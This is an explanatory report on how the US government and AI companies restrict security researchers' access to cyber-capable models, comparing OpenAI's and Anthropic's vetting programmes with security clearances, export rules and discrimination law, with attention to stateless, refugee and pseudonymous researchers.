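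OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Commerce's second letter to Anthropic, it released GPT-5.6 to what *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* calls "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". Quartz (2026) reports that there were 20 partners and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI publicly objected to making this the normal procedure because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for general release.

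The restriction on GPT-5.6, unlike the one on Anthropic, needed no export order and no public rule about foreigners. The government approved named customers, so it did not have to sort a huge number of users by nationality in an evening. But the result was harsher for independent researchers. An American freelancer could at least have told from Lutnick's letter that the government was not barring him, while for GPT-5.6 there were no published criteria he could try to meet.

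OpenAI could legally refuse the White House's request, a choice Anthropic lacked, but refusing was hard because OpenAI had just seen what Commerce could do to a competitor. The executive order had ruled out reading its own framework as a licensing system, but that did not stop Commerce from using a different law.

### The unpublished framework

The framework that the executive order called for was supposed to make such decisions more predictable. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August, but did not release the text. Company staff who attended a briefing could not photograph the document. Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies that were not invited might not submit models for review because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

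People briefed on the framework described parts of it to Axios for *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the 30-day government review, a developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. The sources could not say who would qualify as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government would.

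In September another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to start a review, who in government would see their models or exactly which models the framework covered. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know a frontier model when they made one.

Mayer Brown had suggested a more conventional solution in June. BIS could identify the technical features that worried it, then publish a temporary control that applied to every developer. By early December 2026, BIS had apparently not published such a control for access to AI models, and its November rule on remote computing did not settle the matter.

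## What AI companies check before giving researchers fewer restrictions

The US government has not released its framework for frontier models, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of what they ask of researchers who want fewer refusals. As of early December 2026, neither company's published criteria mention citizenship. Countries still matter in both programmes because the companies restrict where their customers can be and which identity documents they can use. Anthropic also considers who owns an applicant's employer.

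Google tried something similar earlier, on a smaller scale. In April 2025 it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, free to selected organisations, professionals and nonprofits for research. They had to request access through a form.

### Applying to OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products, and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and it includes models that OpenAI trained specially for security. Individuals, enterprises and governments apply through separate routes.

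OpenAI requires people who apply on their own to secure their account before they can start the identity check. They need a paid plan, a physical security key, and a stricter set of login settings called Advanced Account Security. The key is a small device whose login credential nobody can copy, and a passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. These rules address a risk that vetting can't remove, since anyone who hijacks a verified researcher's account also gets the researcher's access.

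Applicants then photograph an original government-issued document and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorization cards as acceptable. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and Daybreak applicants must be at least 18.

OpenAI may also ask about an applicant's security skills and planned work. It says it weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It sets no minimum number of past findings and does not explain how much each factor counts, so a researcher with a short record can't tell whether it is worth applying.

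Organisations go through a different process, in which the identity-checking company Persona first verifies the business and OpenAI then decides whether it is suitable, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red and GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of the specialised models, each need separate approval. In April, government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones, according to a source cited in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

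OpenAI sometimes lets rejected individuals try verification again, but its support staff can't overturn a result or explain the checks behind it. Approved users can lose access by switching off the security settings. Switching them back on doesn't restore it, so they have to verify their identity again and go through another review.

In August 2026 OpenAI removed some individuals from Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. In the user forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one person describes using Blue normally one day and being told the next that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. OpenAI apologised and invited the affected users to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

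### Applying to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic reorganised its programme in October 2026. The current version of its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers, all of which include the company's most capable models.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, triaging and validating vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
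| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan and a physical photo ID. They describe their security work, accept the terms and may have to take a selfie. Anthropic doesn't require certificates or past findings at this tier.

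The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. An established testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent CVE credit (recognition for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability), full membership of an international forum for incident response teams, or an accreditation. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. It also needs public information about its services and a recent test report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house testers must show that the company runs a real security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test.

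Anthropic wants evidence that it can check in a public register or on an issuer's website, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This standard is fair to researchers from countries whose police records Anthropic couldn't verify, because a CVE credit can be checked in the same way wherever the finder lives. It is less helpful to researchers whose best work is covered by confidentiality agreements.

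Anthropic does not list a security clearance among its accepted evidence. Some government vetting is involved indirectly, because it accepts accreditation under CHECK, a British government scheme whose testers normally need a British clearance. A firm can choose another accreditation or use a CVE credit instead.

Organisations applying for Red Team Access must also confirm that they control their staff's devices, restrict outgoing network connections and carry out background checks. Anthropic doesn't specify what those checks must cover, so employers do much of the vetting of individual testers, and they may have their own reasons to ask about nationality.

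Anthropic keeps checking members after it approves them. They normally have to let the company retain their data so it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people who keep failing the identity check can contact the company, and those whose accounts it has banned can appeal.

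### What independent researchers can't get

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) described both tiers as available to approved individuals. By the end of November, the company had limited Red to businesses and enterprises. A few individuals may still have access as an exception, but others can't apply.

The August announcement gives an idea of what they lose. OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% with Blue and 1.5% without it, so Blue made almost no difference for this kind of work.

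OpenAI ran that test itself, and it measured willingness to help rather than skill. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue performed best in a separate test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit within the standard limit of 300 turns. Independent researchers therefore had a model that could do much of the work of developing exploits but refused many direct requests to do so.

The gap has since grown. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models, but the flagship GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards unless the user has Red. A bounty hunter who bought a hardware key and passed every check in November gets no extra help from OpenAI's newest general models.

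Anthropic treats individuals better in this respect, because Defense Access includes its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. But they can't do the more offensive work. If Calif had been one person working on PHP, that person could have used Defense Access to find the memory flaw and confirm that it was real. Building the working exploit that finally got the flaw fixed would have required Red Team Access. But the boundary is hard to draw because confirming a flaw often requires some kind of exploit, and Anthropic warns that its filters still block some permitted work.

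Defense Access covers bug bounty research that people do for themselves. A freelancer who tests a client's systems needs both a tier that allows the testing and separate approval to offer it as a service. He could register a company and apply for Red Team Access with a CVE credit in the company's name. The published rules don't exclude a one-person firm that meets the security requirements. Without the credit, he would need a second tester and would have to wait a year.

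A rule that only organisations can apply affects some nationalities more than others, even though it doesn't mention nationality. An American can set up a company in an afternoon, but an Indian researcher in Texas on a skilled-worker visa is usually tied to one employer, so she can't easily start a testing business on the side.

Some people can use these models indirectly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a product which returns only a patch or an alert is much less risky than direct access to the model. Anthropic's own scanner, Claude Security, gives business customers Mythos 5's findings on code they own. OpenAI has a similar programme with security firms including Accenture and Cloudflare, and its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that the firms keep control of the models.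 These arrangements suit a hospital that wants its software fixed, but not bounty hunters, who look for flaws in other people's products and need to direct the model themselves.

### Where an applicant's country matters

OpenAI publishes a list of countries and territories where customers can use its models through their own software, and it may suspend anyone who connects from elsewhere. The list includes Afghanistan and Bangladesh. Daybreak, however, "isn't available in every region", and the troubleshooting guide doesn't name the excluded regions, so a researcher in a listed country can't be sure that she can use it.

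The identity document must also be issued by a supported country or territory. The issuer often isn't the holder's country of citizenship. An Iranian living in San Diego can use her green card, and one living in Munich can use a German residence permit. An Iranian visiting Munich with only an Iranian passport probably can't verify. Anthropic accepts photo IDs from "most countries" without naming the exceptions, and its examples don't include residence permits.

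People from supported countries sometimes fail identity checks too. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Alenezi describes trying about ten times with a Saudi identity card and passport. A South Korean user in the same thread tried and failed more than 100 times to photograph a national identity card, and the system then refused to start another check. The photographs may have failed for technical reasons, and the repeated attempts may have triggered a block, so these accounts don't show that OpenAI rejected anyone for their nationality. But because OpenAI doesn't give reasons, the two users can't rule that out.

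The Iranian-born Swedish citizen who works in Berlin should have less trouble with either programme. She can show her Swedish passport, and neither company says it asks about a second citizenship, though the passport does record her nationality and place of birth. Anthropic promises to use verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, which would presumably include obeying another export order like the one in June. Even then, Anthropic wouldn't know every verified user's nationality, because a driving licence usually doesn't show it.

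If she applied through her employer, the firm's ownership would matter. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic doesn't serve, such as China. Anthropic argues that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of their employees' preferences.

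Anthropic serves the United Arab Emirates, so her employer's Emirati owner isn't a problem under this rule. If the owner sold the firm to a company in Shenzhen, she would lose access through work. A Chinese citizen working nearby for a German-owned firm would keep his access.

OpenAI is more permissive about ownership, at least for its ordinary services. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that OpenAI blocks direct use from mainland China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models where it offers service, including through subsidiaries in Singapore. Washington accuses some of these companies of links to the Chinese military, though the sales were legal. The report doesn't cover Daybreak, for which OpenAI assesses each organisation itself.

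Anthropic came closest to judging countries in an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, where it told organisations that it considered their "legal and regulatory environment", the risk of diversion and the risk that someone could compel them to give access. It was also more cautious about organisations that mainly served military, intelligence or police customers, including American ones. An American defence contractor with many security-cleared staff could therefore have faced more caution on this point than a Brazilian bank.

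By December Anthropic had removed this list from the page, and it didn't say whether it still considers the same risks. The October reasons covered organisations, not individual applicants. They left plenty of room for judgement, since Anthropic didn't say which countries' laws worried it or whether good security could make up for a risky location.

### Project Glasswing and the US government's role

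Anthropic had already chosen organisations in many countries through Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026 with about 50 partners. These partners used Mythos Preview, which was unreleased at the time, to search their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries.

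Anthropic chose partners mainly by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It didn't publish the list of countries. Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners* repeats one that the Financial Times got from a person familiar with the matter:

- Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom
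- Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland
- India, Japan and South Korea

The list extends well beyond the Five Eyes and includes India and Switzerland, neither of which is a treaty ally of the United States. But it contains no country in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. Many of the partners maintain software that people use in those regions, so a user in Nairobi may benefit from the patches even though no Kenyan organisation appears to have had access to the model.

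Glasswing members are moving into the Specialized Access tier and don't need new approval for current models. Everyone else who applies goes through an in-depth review "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and explain which tasks Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part, whether it can veto an applicant or whether it considers the nationality of an organisation's staff.

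That makes Specialized Access the most likely place for an undisclosed citizenship test. In June, Commerce let approved American organisations give their foreign employees access to Mythos 5, so the government has at least once accepted foreign users under an employer's supervision. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organisations, including foreign ones. People considering jobs at these organisations still couldn't find out in advance whether their citizenship would affect their access.

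OpenAI has dealt with foreign governments more openly. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) lists partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. The current Daybreak rules give no government a role in reviewing applicants.

### The two programmes beside a US clearance

| | Daybreak | Cyber Verification Program | US security clearance |
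|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | No published requirement | No published requirement | US citizens only |
| Who can apply | Individuals for Blue; organisations for either tier | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for any tier | People whom an agency or contractor sponsors |
| Identity | Photo ID from a supported country, or business records | Photo ID from most countries; business registration for organisations | Proof of citizenship, then a full investigation |
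| Reliability | Planned work, security skills and risk | Description of work; proof of skill and employer background checks at higher tiers | Criminal record, finances, past conduct and interviews |
| Foreign ties | Location and country that issued the ID | Location and the employer's ownership | Relatives, contacts, property and other interests abroad |
| Who checks | Persona and OpenAI | Persona and Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | Government investigators and adjudicators |
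| After approval | Monitoring of use and account security | Monitoring of use; organisations confirm their own security | Continuing checks on the person |
| Recourse | Another attempt if OpenAI offers one; no explanation of the decision | New application after seven days; appeal if Anthropic bans the account | Written reasons, a chance to reply and an appeal |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes anything like the clearance system's foreign-influence guideline. Neither says that it asks individuals where their parents live or whether a foreign official could threaten them. Both rely more on what they observe after granting access, such as what a researcher asks the model to do.

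A rejected clearance applicant is treated much better than a rejected Daybreak applicant. The government has to explain its concerns as fully as national security allows, and a contractor's employee can put their case to a judge. But this process is slow. The Moldovan-born analyst waited more than four years for her clearance, while Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days. Someone the company rejects by mistake may be helped more by reapplying the next week than by getting a hearing in two years, if they know what to fix.

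### When a company may refuse a customer for nationality

A company can reject researchers who won't prove their identity or have no security work to show. If it rejected them because they were foreigners, it could face claims under several laws.

The oldest of these laws is section 1981 of title 42 of the US Code, which dates from the years after the Civil War. It gives everyone within the jurisdiction of the United States the same right to make contracts as "white citizens". American courts have long accepted that it protects non-citizens against discrimination by state governments, but they have disagreed about whether it also protects them against discrimination by private businesses.

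In *Bhandari v. First National Bank of Commerce* (1987), a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled that Section 1981 didn't stop a bank from refusing a credit card to an Indian citizen who lived legally in the United States. Congress amended the section in 1991 to cover private discrimination explicitly. In *Anderson v. Conboy* (1998), the federal appeals court in New York held that the amended section prohibits private parties from discriminating against non-citizens.

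OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so the federal appeals court for the western states matters most to them. In *Rajaram v. Meta Platforms* (2024), that court held that section 1981 prohibits discrimination based on citizenship. The plaintiff was an American who said Meta had preferred visa holders. In *Juarez v. Social Finance* (2021), a federal judge in California had already let customers go ahead with a claim against an online lender that turned down immigrants because of their status.

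A person suing under Section 1981 has to show that citizenship, and not some other concern, made the difference. Courts have also read "within the jurisdiction" to exclude people discriminated against abroad. A Canadian could probably sue over a citizens-only rule if they were in Chicago, but probably not if they were in Toronto.

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act is clearer. It requires businesses of every kind to serve people in the state equally, and since 2016 it has listed citizenship and immigration status alongside race and national origin. A business that breaks it can owe at least $4,000 for each offence, plus legal fees. In *White v. Square* (2019), the state's supreme court ruled that someone who visits a website intending to use the service, and finds terms that exclude them, can sue without first signing up. A published rule reserving Red Team Access for US citizens would expose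 the company to such a lawsuit.

A rule about location is much safer under both American laws. They normally apply to people in the United States or California, and a company that refuses everyone connecting from Minsk is not singling out Belarusians in Los Angeles. Anthropic's ownership rule is also hard to challenge as discrimination against a person, because it depends on where a parent company is headquartered. The legal risk of a citizenship rule may partly explain why the published criteria refer to places and firms but never to citizenship, though neither company has said so.

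#### If an export rule requires the refusal

Federal law can require a company to refuse people whom it would otherwise have to serve. A binding federal export rule overrides a conflicting state law. The Unruh Act also allows discrimination based on verified immigration status where federal law requires it. Against a section 1981 claim, the company would argue that it refused the customer because of the export rule.

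A company can use this defence only for refusals that the rule requires. While the June order was in force, Anthropic could have used it to justify refusing a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, but not an Iranian with a green card, because the order did not cover her. The government has since withdrawn the order, so Anthropic could not now use it to justify refusing either of them.

An informal request from officials would be a weaker defence, because it doesn't bind the company. If the White House asked OpenAI to keep foreigners out of Daybreak Red and OpenAI agreed, the company would have to persuade a court that it had some other lawful reason for excluding them. A general fear that Commerce might impose a new order would probably not be enough.

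#### Customers in Britain

The UK's Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race and applies to businesses that serve the public. A company that refuses a customer directly because of nationality can't defend the refusal by arguing that its policy was reasonable. The law makes exceptions for actions that British legislation requires and for proportionate steps to safeguard national security. An American export order isn't British legislation, so a company could break British law by following one.

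The Act also requires a company to justify any rule that doesn't mention nationality but puts people of some nationalities at a disadvantage. The company must show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. OpenAI's supported-country rule for documents could need this justification if, for instance, it shut out someone living in Bristol whose only photo ID was a foreign passport. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, and accepting British residence permits and driving licences makes the rule easier to defend. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a service that an American company runs from California, although both companies have offices in London.

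#### Employees

The Unruh Act doesn't cover employment, so different rules apply when an AI company hires people. The main federal law on citizenship discrimination in hiring and firing protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. It makes an exception where a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires the employer to discriminate. It doesn't protect people on temporary visas, though they may be able to bring a claim under section 1981.

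Anthropic collects job applicants' nationality, citizenship and country of birth, along with evidence of their right to work, so it could apply a nationality rule to its own staff far more precisely than to its customers.

Under Red Team Access, Anthropic approves an organisation, which then decides which members of its testing team get the 75 places. If a bank gave them only to American citizens, a French tester in its New York office would have a complaint against the bank under section 1981. She would have little complaint against Anthropic, because she would have been eligible under its published rules.

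## Stateless people, refugees and researchers whose records cannot be checked

OpenAI and Anthropic start their vetting with a government-issued photo ID, and American clearance and export rules start with a person's country. Some researchers are stateless, and others can't safely ask their country for a passport or a police certificate.

The UN *Convention relating to the Status of Stateless Persons* (1954) defines a stateless person as someone whom no country treats as its national "under the operation of its law". The word "operation" matters because officials may refuse to treat someone as a citizen even when the text of a nationality law seems to include them. The European Network on Statelessness' *Toolkit to identify and address statelessness in Germany* (2025) warns that German authorities sometimes read only the text of a foreign law, and so conclude that people have a nationality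 they can't use.

A refugee is outside their country and has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. Most refugees still have a nationality, and many stateless people have never fled, but some people are both refugees and stateless. UN figures for 2023 show about 29,000 stateless people in Germany and, in a separate count, 13,767 stateless refugees.

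The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) put the world's stateless population at 4.5 million at the end of 2025, 3% more than a year earlier. About 41% were Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar. The total in UNHCR's *Global Trends 2025* (2026) includes people of undetermined nationality, some of whom may turn out to be citizens of a country. But only 100 countries supplied data, and some countries with known stateless populations supplied none, so UNHCR thinks the true number is much higher. Even Germany, which keeps detailed statistics, had 29,495 people on record as stateless at the end of 2023 and another 96,260 whose nationality was unclear or missing. Nobody appears to have counted how many stateless people are vulnerability researchers, though there are probably few.

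### Papers for people without a passport

The 1954 Convention requires its members to give identity papers to stateless people who have no valid travel document, and travel documents to those staying lawfully in the country. The 1951 Refugee Convention provides a similar travel document for refugees. Germany is a party to both treaties but reserved the right not to apply the 1954 Convention's requirement to issue identity papers.

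| Person in Germany | Travel document | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised refugee | Refugee travel document | Refugee status |
| Recognised stateless person | Travel document for stateless people | A residence permit |
| Exile whose own state won't renew a passport | Foreigners' travel document | Approval by the local authority |

These travel documents are proper security documents. *Travel documents* (Riemer, Rau and Schalast, 2026) reports that the refugee version has a chip holding the owner's facial image and fingerprints, and is usually valid for up to three years. The Council of the EU lists nine German travel documents for non-nationals in its register of authentic documents, so someone checking one can see what a real one looks like. The international standard for machine-readable passports also has a nationality code for stateless people, XXA.

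Germany has no dedicated procedure for deciding whether someone is stateless. Officials consider the question only when a person applies for something else, such as asylum or a residence permit, and one office's finding doesn't bind other offices. The applicant carries most of the burden of proof. German guidance ranks evidence in five levels, from official documents down to the applicant's own statement, and officials are supposed to accept the lower levels when better evidence is impossible or unreasonable to get. In practice, according to the European Network on Statelessness, they tend to insist on documents.

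Germany often grants only "tolerated stay", usually renewed every few months, to people it has refused a residence permit but can't deport. People with this status can't get the travel document for stateless people.

Suppose a Kurdish researcher was born in Syria, which never recognised her as a citizen. She has lived in Leipzig for ten years, has a residence permit and a German travel document for stateless people, and has been publicly credited with finding five vulnerabilities.

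### A clearance without a country of citizenship

A stateless researcher can't get an American security clearance, because she isn't a US citizen. She doesn't fit the Limited Access Authorization for non-citizens either, because officials must be able to approve the release of information to the applicant's country of citizenship, and the applicant must prove her foreign citizenship. She has no citizenship, and the rules don't appear to let her substitute her country of residence.

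The background investigation would be less of a problem because it covers the last ten years, and she has spent all of them in Germany, where police, employers and universities keep good records. If she had arrived only four years ago, investigators would need six years of records from wartime Syria, and a senior Pentagon official would have to approve an incomplete investigation.

If she had spent the same ten years in Ottawa, Canada could have considered her for a Secret clearance, and those years would also have counted toward New Zealand's requirement for a checkable background. The American citizenship rule blocks her even though she has the records that such rules are partly meant to guarantee.

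### Which country export law gives her

Suppose she visits Seattle and an American firm wants to show her controlled source code. The Export Administration Regulations treat showing her the code as an export to the country where she most recently obtained citizenship or permanent residence. If she is a permanent resident of Germany, that country is Germany, and the exception for cybersecurity items covers the release.

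After ten years on temporary permits, though, she would have no such country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to decide where her ties are stronger. Her job and bank account are in Leipzig, but her parents are in Syria. The bureau would probably choose Germany. If it chose Syria, which is in the most restricted country group, the exception would not apply. The bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which describe this test, date from before 2013 and don't mention stateless people.

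Permanent residence may give the researcher a country only temporarily. In an example from the FAQs, an Indian citizen with British permanent residence counts as British only while he keeps that residence. If the researcher moved to Texas and let her German permanent residence lapse, she would again have no country under the rule until she got a green card or US asylum.

The arms regulations also count former citizenships, but she has never been a Syrian citizen, so this doesn't tie her to Syria. The regulations' own test doesn't mention birthplace, but guidance from the University of Pittsburgh tells its staff that the State Department looks at country of birth and all current citizenships. A cautious compliance office might follow that guidance and treat her as Syrian, even though Syria denied her nationality.

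If an employer needs an export licence for a stateless or refugee researcher, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) require a legible copy of a valid passport, along with her visa and work authorisation. They also call for her place of birth and a full explanation of every gap in her education and employment. Someone who spent two years in a refugee camp can explain the gap but may have no proof. The guidelines do not specify whether a Convention travel document can replace the passport. The bureau's stated policy is to approve a licence if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the applicant accepts its conditions, so a patient employer might well obtain one.

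Refugees can fare better or worse than she does, depending on which country protected them. A refugee admitted to the United States is not a foreign person and needs no licence. German refugee status has no such effect, so a Syrian citizen with asylum in Leipzig still counts as Syrian until he gets permanent residence or a new citizenship.

By contrast, Article 8 of the 1954 Convention forbids member states to apply exceptional measures to stateless people solely because they used to be nationals of a particular state. It is debatable whether an export licence is an exceptional measure, and the United States has never joined the Convention.

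The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models covered every foreign person, wherever they were, so it would have excluded a stateless researcher without anyone having to assign her a country.

### The document-and-selfie check

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how it treats travel documents issued to refugees or stateless people. There also appears to be no public account of a stateless researcher applying to either programme.

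A stateless person may be able to meet OpenAI's requirement for an ID "issued by your country's government", because OpenAI accepts residence permits. Governments issue these to foreigners, so "your country" can't only mean a country of citizenship. A German residence permit, for example, should qualify if it is an unexpired card with the holder's photo, full name and date of birth.

Anthropic asks for a photo ID issued by "a government". Its examples don't include residence permits or Convention travel documents, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a refugee or stateless researcher can't know whether Anthropic will accept either until they submit one.

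A German driving licence would be the simplest solution, because both companies list driving licences and neither requires the document to show a nationality. A stateless researcher who has one may therefore pass easily, but others have to rely on less common papers.

The check could still fail if the software doesn't recognise an unusual document. This is a bigger problem at OpenAI, where staff can't override a result, especially for someone with only one document. People with tolerated stay in Germany are likely to fail the check at both companies, because Germany normally records that status on paper and both companies refuse temporary paper IDs.

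Two companies that follow the same German identification rules can accept different documents, so the same customer could pass at one and fail at the other. N26 (2025), a German online bank, accepts residence permits only from some nationalities, and only if they are valid for at least a year. Kontist, which offers business accounts in Germany, accepts only passports and national identity cards, not residence permits or driving licences (*Which identification documents are accepted*).

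### Exiles whose former state still has power over them

A state can cause trouble for an exile by refusing to renew a passport. Belarus has stopped renewing its citizens' passports abroad, and according to the European Network on Statelessness' *Germany* (2025), Germany's foreign minister responded by asking local authorities to give Belarusian activists and journalists a foreigners' travel document. Both AI companies refuse expired documents, so a Belarusian researcher in Berlin whose only photo ID was her passport could lose her chance of access when it expired. She would avoid this problem if she also had a German residence card or driving licence.

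These papers don't protect her relatives. If her brother still lives in Minsk, officials can threaten him whether or not they regard her as a citizen. The same is true of the Kurdish researcher's parents in Syria. A government can't withhold a passport from someone who has become stateless, but it still has power over people within its borders. An American adjudicator would examine that risk closely, as one did for the Iraqi-born linguist. Neither company says it asks about this risk.

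Background checks can endanger exiles, because an exile who asks her former government for a police certificate may have to reveal where she lives and what she does. The European Network on Statelessness advises against anyone contacting officials of a country where the person fears persecution. Canada's screening rules accept other evidence of a clean record in such cases. An employer that runs background checks for Anthropic's Red Team Access could do the same, because Anthropic doesn't specify what those checks must include.

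### Researchers who work under a pseudonym

Some researchers publish under a pseudonym because they expose government spyware, or because the hacking laws where they live could be used against them. They may have a valid passport, but nothing public links the name in it to their work.

Both companies need a researcher's legal name for the identity check, but the check doesn't have to make the name public. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds the ID images, and Anthropic says it doesn't share identity data beyond its fraud-prevention partners unless valid legal process requires it. This is reasonable protection against curious strangers, but less reassuring to a researcher who fears a government that might obtain a court order or hack the database.

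Getting credit for her work is harder. Anthropic tells applicants to make sure the name on their evidence matches the person it is verifying, so a bug bounty profile under a handle won't match. She can still apply for Defense Access by describing her work, since that tier doesn't require past findings, but she can't use her best evidence. OpenAI considers "trust verification" but doesn't explain whether a pseudonymous record counts.

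She could make the link privately by posting a code chosen by the company from her bounty account, or by signing a message with the cryptographic key she used for earlier reports. Either would show that she controls the pseudonym today, though accounts and keys can change hands. A bounty platform that had already paid her under her legal name could give stronger confirmation. The company could then record only that the two identities matched and delete the pseudonym, so that a later leak wouldn't expose her. Neither company's published rules provide for any of these steps.

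### What can replace a home country's records

Article 25 of the 1954 Convention requires the country where a stateless person lives to provide the certificates that a foreigner's own government would normally supply. Others should believe these certificates unless there is proof to the contrary. AI companies have no duty to follow this rule, but they could accept German papers from a stateless researcher living in Germany because the researcher has no government of their own to supply them.

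Host-country records are strongest on identity and recent history. The Kurdish researcher's permits, tax records and registered addresses can show that one person has lived in Leipzig under one name for ten years, and a German police certificate can show that she has no relevant convictions in Germany. None of these documents proves who she was in Syria. German documents sometimes carry a note that the personal details are based on the holder's own statement, so a genuine card may show a name that nobody has been able to check.

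An employer can confirm what a researcher does and that somebody supervises her, and it has something to lose if she misuses a tool. Freelancers have no employer to vouch for them, but other researchers could, and they may know far more about a freelancer's conduct than any government does. However, friends tend to give generous references, newcomers may have no referees, and dishonest people with good connections may have several. An AI company could reduce these problems by asking for references from people who had handled the freelancer's security reports, such as a vendor's security team, and by checking that they really worked there.

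A verified disclosure record is the best evidence of skill and some evidence of reliability. A researcher credited with five vulnerabilities can probably find real flaws, and the vendors can confirm whether she kept them private until a patch was ready. But the credit is usually just a name or handle in a public entry, so a company vetting her still has to establish that it belongs to her and how much of the work she did. The record also omits any flaws she sold instead of reporting.

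None of these records can show whether Syrian officials might threaten her parents. A police file from Damascus wouldn't show that either.

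## What nationality says about risk, and what exclusion costs

An AI company that turned away researchers by nationality would lose people who find and report flaws. It would also keep out some who might misuse its models or pass the results to a foreign state. Bug bounty payments give a rough idea of the loss. The benefit is harder to estimate, because nationality is at best indirect evidence of who will break the rules or give in to a government.

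### Where vulnerability researchers live

In the year to June 2026, Microsoft paid more than $20 million in bug bounties to 562 researchers in 64 countries, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). For the year before, Microsoft (2025) reported $17 million for 344 researchers in 59 countries. A country counts even if only one researcher lived there, so these totals don't show how many lived in each.

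Google's programme is about the same size. It paid $17.1 million to 747 researchers in 2025 (heise online, *Google*), and Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes them only as based "in countries around the globe". HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies, reported $89.1 million in payments and 92,194 valid reports for the year to June 2026, also without a breakdown by country (HackerOne, 2026).

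Bugcrowd, a rival platform, surveyed more than 2,000 of its users for *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026). The ten most common countries were India, Bangladesh, Egypt, the United States, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Kenya, Indonesia and Turkey, though Bugcrowd gives no percentages. The United States is the only Five Eyes country among them, and Turkey is the only other NATO member.

Researchers in the United States do better when measured by earnings. Security Magazine reports that in 2019 they earned 19% of all HackerOne bounties, followed by researchers in India (10%), Russia (8%), China (7%), Germany (5%) and Canada (4%). *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) reproduces figures from an unnamed platform for what American firms paid through it in 2021. Researchers in the United States and the European Union each received about 15% of that money, and those in China received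 10%.

These two sets of payments are old, but they allow a rough estimate for each group of countries.

| Share of bounty payments | United States | Five Eyes | Today's NATO members |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, 2019 | 19% | 23–35% | 28–75% |
| Unnamed platform, 2021 | 15% | At least 15% | Roughly 30% or more |
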